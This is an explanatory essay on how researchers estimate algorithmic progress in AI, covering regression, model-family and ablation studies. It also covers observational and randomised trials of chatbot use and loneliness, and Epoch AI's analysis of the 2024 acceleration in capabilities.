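L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

Y is a model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. The coefficients α_year and β_year measure how fast the two errors shrink over time when N and D stay the same. Nothing in the equation describes an actual algorithm, so the calendar stands in for all of them. (In their main version they set E to zero, because their data could not pin it down, and gave each of their three test texts its own A and B.)

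The rate of progress is a ratio of estimated coefficients. For data, the ratio is β_year/β = 0.036/0.040 = 0.9, so one year of progress had the same effect as using e^0.9, or 2.5, times as much data. The same calculation for parameters gives only 1.06. Multiplying the two gives a 2.6-fold yearly gain for compute, so the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 9 months. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, from repeatedly resampling their data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3.

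Neither α_year nor β_year is statistically significant by itself. When resampling raised one estimate, it tended to lower the other, so their combined effect varied much less than either. The data therefore suggest that models needed less compute over time, but give little evidence of whether this came from better use of parameters or of text.

Ho and colleagues also extrapolate their estimate to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. They call this extrapolation naive and say they never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their dataset. The extrapolated gain is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over ten years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 340-fold, while one of 4.5 months gives a gain of about 100 million-fold.

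They estimate that the physical compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same period. Using a Shapley decomposition, they attribute about 60% to 95% of the improvement between pairs of models to larger models and datasets, and the rest to algorithms. Scale accounts for 59% of the improvement between a 2012 model and a 2016 one, and 95% between a 2018 model and OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

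The regression can also estimate the effect of one innovation separately. The *transformer*, the design behind almost all current language models, dates from 2017, and 103 of the models in the dataset use it. Adding a term for it gives a *compute-equivalent gain* of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), meaning that a developer without the transformer would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to get the same performance. That gain equals about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

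### Two trends that rise together

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In an invented example, every developer doubles its compute twice a year and scores rise by 3 points a year. Each row of the table fits that history perfectly.

| Points from doubling compute | Yearly points from compute | Yearly points from algorithms | Algorithmic progress per year |
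|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.3-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 16-fold |

In the last row, algorithms add as many points as four doublings of compute, or a 16-fold increase. Halving the assumed effect of compute from 1 point to 0.5 raises the estimate of algorithmic progress from 2-fold to 16-fold.

To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, the analyst needs models whose compute departs from the trend over time, such as two models from the same month with different amounts of compute. A regression that controls for date estimates the effect of compute entirely from these departures. The estimate is therefore reliable only if whatever led some developers to use more compute than others at the same time did not also affect their models' performance in other ways.

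### Developers choose their compute

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this reason is probably related to the quality of their algorithms. The equation above treats all developers as equally good on any given date, so that in 2025 Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory would all have had the same algorithms. Whitfill adds a term ε for how much better a developer's algorithms are than the average for the date. To keep the mathematics simple, he considers only the error from limited data:

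ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

Nobody has measured ε, so the regression leaves it out. But ε is probably related to D, because developers can see how well their algorithms do in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use.

Let r be the true rate of progress, β_year/β, and let g be the yearly growth of ln D. Let V be the variance of ln D that remains after removing its trend over time, and S the covariance between ln D and ε. With a large enough sample, the regression's estimate of r will be

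r − (r + g) × S / (V + S)

If better algorithms go with more data, S is positive and the regression understates algorithmic progress. It attributes some of the benefit of better algorithms to larger datasets, and since datasets also grew over time, it attributes too much of the historical improvement to that growth and too little to the passing years. If better algorithms go with less data, S is negative and the regression overstates algorithmic progress, provided that V + S stays above zero.

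S could plausibly be positive or negative. The firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make S positive. As an example of how S could be negative, Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and wants only to release the leading model. Anthropic could then lead with a modest dataset and would have no reason to use a bigger one.

Whitfill ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact size of these errors too seriously, because it depends on his assumption about how much algorithms differ between developers.

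The simulations show how large the error could be, but not its direction. Whitfill looks for a clue to the direction by comparing exponents. The estimate of β from controlled experiments is about 0.37, and selection can't affect it because the experimenters kept the algorithms fixed. The regression estimate is about 0.04. Dividing β_year by 0.37 instead of 0.04 makes the estimated rate of progress about nine times slower, which reduces the yearly gain in data efficiency from 2.5-fold to 1.1-fold.

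Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument" and says that the two exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection. Ho and colleagues had already offered one. Most of their models used between about 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and they say their data can barely distinguish a steep scaling law from a shallow one in that range. Their exponents are also close to those Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in earlier experiments, so not all the experiments contradict them.

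Whitfill's own formulas give another reason to doubt the ninefold figure. For selection to lower β from 0.37 to 0.04, S/V would have to be about −0.89. That much selection would also inflate the coefficient on time, so the true β_year would be 0.036 − 0.33g, which is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Whitfill's simulated results imply a similar rate for the models in this sample. Algorithms would then have had to get worse every year, which is absurd. At least in the simplified equation, something other than selection must explain much of the gap between the exponents, though selection could still cause a smaller error in either direction.

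### Looking for a fairer comparison

Mertens and colleagues used fixed effects for each developer, which remove only advantages that stay constant over time. Their study had too few models to let those advantages vary. A developer also chooses which of its own designs to scale up, so the selection that worries Whitfill can occur within a single company.

A better comparison uses *model families*, sets of models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data. Within a family ε is the same for every model, so it can't be confused with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes this approach, using a capability score that combines many benchmarks:

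capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k comes from comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The remainder, b, measures algorithmic quality. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly progress | 95% interval |
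|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Because k is the denominator of an exponent, modest differences in k between model families produce large differences in the estimate. The choice of later models also matters, since tracking the models with the highest b on each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from 6-fold to 9-fold.

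Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the idea to METR's time horizon. They took the slope from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that doubling compute raises the horizon by about 37%, which is an exponent of 0.454. The formula for algorithmic progress, with growth rates in natural logarithms, is

growth from algorithms = (growth of time horizon / 0.454) − growth of compute

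On a natural-log scale, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year, and compute that grows 4-fold a year grows by 1.39. The formula then gives 1.23, or about 3.4-fold a year. The published estimate from the actual data is 3.5-fold, with an interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues also corrected for a flaw in treating model families as experiments. Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter and probably used their compute less efficiently. Without a correction, the regression would underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. Even with the correction, they advise caution about applying a slope estimated from two families to other developers' models.

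Economists often deal with this kind of selection by finding an *instrument*, something that changes the supposed cause but has no other connection with the outcome. The effect of compute is then

difference in performance between instrument groups / difference in compute between instrument groups

Suppose a chip supplier can't fill all its orders and uses a lottery to choose which developers get chips. The winners train with 4 times as much compute as the losers, and their models score 6 points higher on average. Four times is two doublings, so each doubling adds 3 points. Better algorithms don't improve a developer's chance of winning the lottery, so they can't explain the difference.

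Real events that change a developer's compute can also affect its work on algorithms, which makes them poor instruments. Export controls reduce the compute available to Chinese developers, but a shortage of chips also gives them a reason to look for more efficient algorithms. A delay in building a data centre reduces compute too, but researchers may spend the extra months improving the design. A developer's budget is also a poor instrument, because investors give more money to companies that they think have good algorithms. Whitfill recommends looking for an instrument but doesn't name one, and no estimate in a later review for Epoch AI uses one. Nobody seems to have found a convincing one. Even a valid instrument might give a very imprecise estimate, since only a few companies train frontier models.

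### Where the estimates stand in 2026

One of the researchers behind the 2024 study wrote that review, in which he calls Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The published estimates he collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error ranges. One is by Scher, who looked at how the compute needed for fixed levels of capability fell over time. The review's main estimates are as follows.

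| Estimate | Central value per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, slope from model families | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ordinary regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher's overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

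The ranges are of different kinds. Scher's is an 80% interval, while the first range for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers the intervals from all three families. Because it comes from updated data, the range for Ho and colleagues is much wider than the one they first published, which was equivalent to about 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study.

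Scher's approach needs no estimate of the effect of compute, but it often relies on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over twelve months, that fivefold reduction becomes 5^12, or about 244 million-fold a year. The reviewer dismisses such results as outliers.

His own best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This includes progress in *post-training*, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant or a reasoning model. Public data on post-training compute are too sparse to show a trend, so this part of the guess has little evidence.

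He thinks that progress of several-fold a year is still likely, partly because different methods agree on it. But the methods share evidence, which makes their agreement less reassuring. For example, two of the studies in the table rely on the Llama 3.1 family and on compute figures from Epoch AI. A more direct method is to compare GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU with about the same training compute, which implies progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Training on similar questions might explain some of the difference.

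The remaining uncertainty matters for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, warns that governments can't restrain dangerous AI by monitoring large computer clusters if developers come to need only small ones. The compute requirement would fall 1,000-fold in a little over six years at the 3-fold rate, but in less than two years at the 60-fold rate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without additional chips or human researchers. This happened in 49% of the simulations. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

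### Better data or better algorithms?

The reviewer doubts that "algorithmic progress" is a good name for what these regressions measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. He doesn't think their designs differ by nearly enough to explain that.

He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter their data heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data.

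Some of the apparent gain may come from leaving out the compute used to train teacher models. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger teacher, kept 97% of the teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A regression would show this as a 33-fold improvement in efficiency, although training both models took 103% of the compute used for the teacher alone.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some studies, including *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to exclude such models and still find fast progress. Ho and colleagues' regression also attributed most of the improvement to the data term, as the data explanation predicts. But that term doesn't separate the effect of better text from that of algorithms that learn more from the same text, and the reviewer says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to the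 parameter term.

Data quality could also bias the estimates in the way Whitfill describes. Companies that can afford the largest training runs can also afford the best data, so a regression may attribute some of the benefit of good data to compute and understate progress from everything else. The opposite error would occur if developers chose data to suit the benchmarks, because scores would then improve faster than the models' usefulness for other work. The reviewer thinks this should make people slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress.

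If better data explains much of the progress, a newcomer can't assume it will benefit at the same rate. It can learn a new algorithm from a published paper, but it would have to buy or create data that other companies keep private.

The regressions also assume that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales among the data that researchers most need. Past training runs provide few of the necessary comparisons because developers rarely train an old design with a modern amount of compute.

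## Checking observational answers against later experiments

Researchers can make some of the missing comparisons themselves by training old designs again. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which innovations lay behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from their regression. (Neil Thompson is an author of both studies, so this is partly a team checking its own work.)

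### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Modern component | What it does | Extra compute without it |
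|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Keeps internal signals in a steady range | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimiser | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary position encoding | Tracks the order of words | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | Shapes each unit's response | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Slows the adjustments as training goes on | Under 1.05-fold |

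These gains are modest, and together they yield less than their product. If the separate gains multiplied, a Transformer with older versions of everything except the optimiser would need 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The team also trained an *LSTM*, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running memory. Moving from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, instead of the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

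For example, suppose two components both keep training stable. A model with both needs 100 units of compute, a model with either one needs 200, and a model with neither needs 250. Each ablation suggests a twofold gain, so multiplying them predicts a fourfold gain, but the real gain is 2.5-fold. Whichever component developers added first saved only 50 units. An ablation measures a component's effect as if it were added last, so the result depends on order, as it does when dividing credit in a regression. Gundlach and colleagues compare ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T.

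The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. By the second method, the refinements to the Transformer fall only slightly short of the predicted 3.55.

### An advantage that grows with compute

At this small scale, the known innovations fall far short of 22,000-fold. Multiplying 7.9 by published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2), better data (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6) gives about 76, and the ablations suggest that even this is too high.

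Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, had proposed an explanation, which is that the most important innovations save far more compute in large models than in small ones. His team's experiments used a model of a single size, so they relied on the research literature to decide which innovations were of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea by training Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

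L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster, the compute that an LSTM would need to match it pulls further and further ahead:

Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a stricter loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. The 2017-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the later refinements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

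The single gain of 7.2-fold from Ho and colleagues' regression is about right for the tiny models and about a tenth of the extrapolated figure for 2017. (Gundlach and colleagues compare their 77 with a figure of 60 that they attribute to the same study.)

### Rebuilding a decade of progress

The other change that matters more at larger scales corrected the rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into the model, so ten times as much compute meant about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the model Chinchilla, found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Following the 2020 rule wastes little compute in small models and more in large ones.

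Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the gains at the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, following Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the ablated refinements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. An earlier version of the study attributed close to 90% to scale-dependent changes, but its estimate of the total, 6,930-fold, was roughly twice as large. The paper's conference abstract still gives that earlier total.

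### Fast progress and no progress from the same models

These results suggest how a regression on calendar time can go wrong. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) imagines that developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. Each year's models would still pull further ahead of what an LSTM could do with the same compute. Ho and colleagues' main equation gives every model the same scaling exponents, so it can't represent this widening gap. Because compute rises over time, an analyst who used the equation would attribute the gap to the passing years and find steady algorithmic progress after 2018, even though the algorithms had stayed the same.

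The measured rate also depends on which old algorithm the analyst uses as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose compute grows each year as it has historically. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold. With an invented starting advantage of 100 over LSTMs, the series looks like this:

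| Year | Advantage over an LSTM | Advantage over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 163-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold | 2-fold |
| Progress per year | 63% | 0% |

Both columns are correct. The first is useful for judging how far the field has come since LSTMs, and the second for judging whether this year's algorithms are better than last year's.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies the study's earlier figures to a developer whose compute never grows. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

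Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold progress a year therefore describes fairly well what happened to developers at the frontier, for whom the reconstruction gives about 2.1-fold. But their estimate is poor evidence of a steady flow of new algorithms that would have helped everyone equally.

### How much the experiments can support

The largest Transformers in the scaling experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents can change them greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes 22,000, so the experiments don't establish that Ho and colleagues' total was too high. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most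 of the gain on a log scale in these variations, so their share is more trustworthy than the total.

The LSTM's exponent is the least reliable number in the calculation, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, an older optimiser, was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

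The ablations also didn't vary the training data, which is a larger omission. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined seven model recipes with seven text collections, all from 2019 to 2025, and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. This supports the suspicion that much "algorithmic progress" is really due to better data.

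The gains from data and models seem to overlap too. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up on a benchmark's scale needn't multiply on the scale of compute. Multiplying the separate gains, 12-fold and 3.7-fold, gives 44-fold, while Patel and Han's yearly figure for both together, 1.57-fold, comes to about 15-fold over six years.

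Filtering data may also help less as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because their capacity is limited, and Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps small training runs but harms very large ones. If so, the 12-fold figure is too high for frontier models. The small-scale figure for the Transformer also failed to hold for larger models, though it was too low.

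Correcting some omissions would strengthen the case for scale dependence. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2-fold, while Forethought points to estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, both from studies in which the advantage grows with compute. These estimates disagree widely, but if either is right, there was some progress relative to ordinary Transformers, and the figures in the last column of the table above should be higher.

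Nobody has a comparable measurement for post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Forethought thinks it probably works better at larger scales, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward success, but concedes the evidence isn't conclusive. Small experiments also miss innovations that save no compute in a small model but stop a large training run from failing. Patel and Han think much work on model design helped mainly by preventing such failures.

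### What the chatbot trial randomised

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports an observational study and an experiment on chatbots and well-being, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran at the same time. The observational study used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support. It compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, with randomly chosen voice mode users.

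Power users' conversations contained more of every kind of cue, in some cases more than twice as many. The comparison can't show whether heavy use caused attachment to ChatGPT or resulted from it. Following about 6,000 power users over time didn't answer this either. Most changed little, and of the few who did change, some showed more cues and others fewer. Phang and colleagues say they lacked the information to tell whether the model or something else in these people's lives caused these changes.

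The experiment is the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who randomised only some of what they compared.

| Comparison | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Researchers, at random | Voice users less lonely and less dependent, at equal daily use |
| Personal or open-ended topics | Researchers, at random | Personal topics: slightly lonelier, less dependent, at equal daily use |
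| More or less time per day | Participants | Longer use: lonelier, less sociable, more dependent |
| Chatbot or no chatbot | Nobody | No comparison group |

Even the first two results aren't purely experimental, because they compare people "at equal daily use". Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked, which the assigned mode affected. People assigned to text averaged 4.4 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging one. Adjusting for time therefore repeats Fisher's mistake of controlling for an intermediate outcome. If longer use makes people lonelier, the adjustment hides some of the harm that voice causes.

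Randomly assigning people to a chatbot with a voice is not a valid instrument for estimating how talking time affects loneliness, even if it changes how long they talk. The voice could also change loneliness directly, for instance by feeling more like company.

The trial also lost most of its participants, with 981 of the 2,539 recruited completing it. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but the 39% who finished may differ between groups. If people who felt worse were more likely to quit one version of the chatbot than another, that version would look better than it was.

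Phang and colleagues emphasise that both studies link heavy use with dependence and less socialising. This agreement is weaker support for a causal effect than it seems, because people in both studies chose how much to use ChatGPT. Whatever leads lonely people to talk to it for longer would affect both results in the same way.

### Trials that controlled the exposure

Two later trials came closer to testing chatbot use itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports both. In one, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, run in parallel, 1,506 different people from the same pool had a single conversation. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to actively seeking a relationship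 with the user, and assigned them to participants at random. They also randomised the topics and whether the model remembered earlier chats. Almost nine in ten people finished each trial.

The relationship-seeking versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale. People at first found these versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of use. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT caused the fall in loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial, although Kirk and colleagues tested a different model on British participants.

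Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI away instead. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked more than thirty AI assistants in their browsers. A random half lost access for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

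The effect is small, but it bears on the earlier studies in two ways. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* had found no significant effect on loneliness among 183 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would usually miss an effect of 0.1. (It also tested starting to use a chatbot, which may not be the opposite of stopping.)

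The other concerns time. If the minutes that people spend with a chatbot make them lonelier, the heaviest users should gain most from giving it up. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern, though people who had held an account for longer did benefit more. This is only weak evidence against reading Fang and colleagues' result as an effect of time, because participants estimated their own use and the two studies covered different amounts of it. Everyone in the newer trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, while the average in the older one was about 5 minutes. Zhao and colleagues didn't randomise account age either, so early adopters may have benefited more because they differ from other users in other ways.

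The change may be due to what participants did instead of using AI. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a non-experimental study, likewise links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people.

The estimated effect of a chatbot depends on what it is compared with, much as the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. In another experiment, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have helped. Whether a chatbot is good for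 someone could therefore depend on whether they would otherwise watch videos or call a friend.

### From components back to history

Even a good experiment on components may not explain a particular history, because what happened also depended on the choices people made around those components. The 352-fold gain compares a Transformer with an LSTM at 2023 levels of compute. But if nobody had invented the Transformer in 2017, developers might not have used that much compute to train LSTMs, and AI in 2023 would then have differed by more than the comparison suggests.

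Researchers might also have found the Transformer later. Forethought argues that an innovation whose advantage grows with compute becomes hard to miss, since today even a badly built Transformer might beat an LSTM 100-fold. If so, the gains would have come without the 2017 invention, which may have brought them forward by a few years. No ablation can distinguish these possible histories, because all of them contain the same two designs.

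The 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla's rule assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's. Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used, so they accept that their calculation is not causal evidence.

Matching a known total doesn't confirm an explanation either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post offers only a plausible guess at the causes of this roughly 600-fold fall: cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), engineering (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). These multiply to 600, but so would 6, 2, 2.5 and 20, which would raise data's share of the logarithmic fall from about a third to nearly half. Choosing between such accounts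 would require training the 2019 and modern versions in several combinations, as Patel and Han did, and at the scale where the fall in cost occurred.

The chatbot trials leave a similar gap. They measured average changes in loneliness and attachment over a few weeks in volunteers, whom Kirk and colleagues also monitored continuously for safety. Averages can't show what happened to one person, and none of the trials was large enough to measure an effect on suicide or delusions. A court considering Adam Raine's death would therefore still have to rely mainly on his own record.

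## Why AI progress sped up in 2024, examined by all three methods

No experiment so far has tested why AI progress sped up in 2024, so any explanation has to come mainly from the record. The evidence for the speed-up comes mostly from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and about 15.5 afterwards. That is 85% faster, which the summary of the findings rounds up to 90%.

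### How certain the speed-up and its date are

Epoch AI selected the 17 models that had set a new record from 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It then used change-point estimation to look for a change of pace, fitting two straight lines that had to meet at the break. Of 5,000 possible dates for the break, 8 April 2024 fitted best.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
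| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable numbers. Two standard criteria that penalize this flexibility still favor the bend, by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. But the analysis didn't test a smooth exponential curve, and if progress had been speeding up gradually all along, there would be no break to explain.

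Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four capability measures and checked how well they predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it did so at a particular moment.

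In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that record scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, the record rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

That average of 6 points includes nearly a year in which the top score barely rose. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. GPT-4 may have been unusually advanced for its time, in which case part of the question is why progress was so slow in the year after it.

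### Six candidate causes and their traces

| Candidate cause | What the record should contain if this was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Scores turn upward when reasoning models appear |
| More computation per answer | The same model scores much higher when it can work for longer |
| Better training data | Non-reasoning models also start to improve faster |
| More training compute | Training compute starts to grow faster around 2024 |
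| Training aimed at benchmarks | Scores speed up only on the kinds of test that developers trained for |
| AI speeding up AI research | AI was already giving researchers a lot of help by early 2024 |

The obvious objection to the reasoning explanation is its timing. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and 24 days after the end of the break's 90% interval. A cause can't come after its effect, so on these dates the explanation fails a hoop test.

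But the estimated April date is weaker evidence than it looks, because two lines with the break fixed at 12 September fit the same 17 scores almost as well. R² drops from 0.965 to 0.960, and the likelihood ratio in favor of April is only about 3.

Requiring the lines to meet also tends to make the estimated break too early. In the September 2026 update, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for the others. A fit that doesn't allow a jump can reach those higher scores only by starting to climb sooner. The reasoning line crosses the other one in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so a jump in September could easily produce an estimated break in April. The timing therefore doesn't rule out reasoning as a cause.

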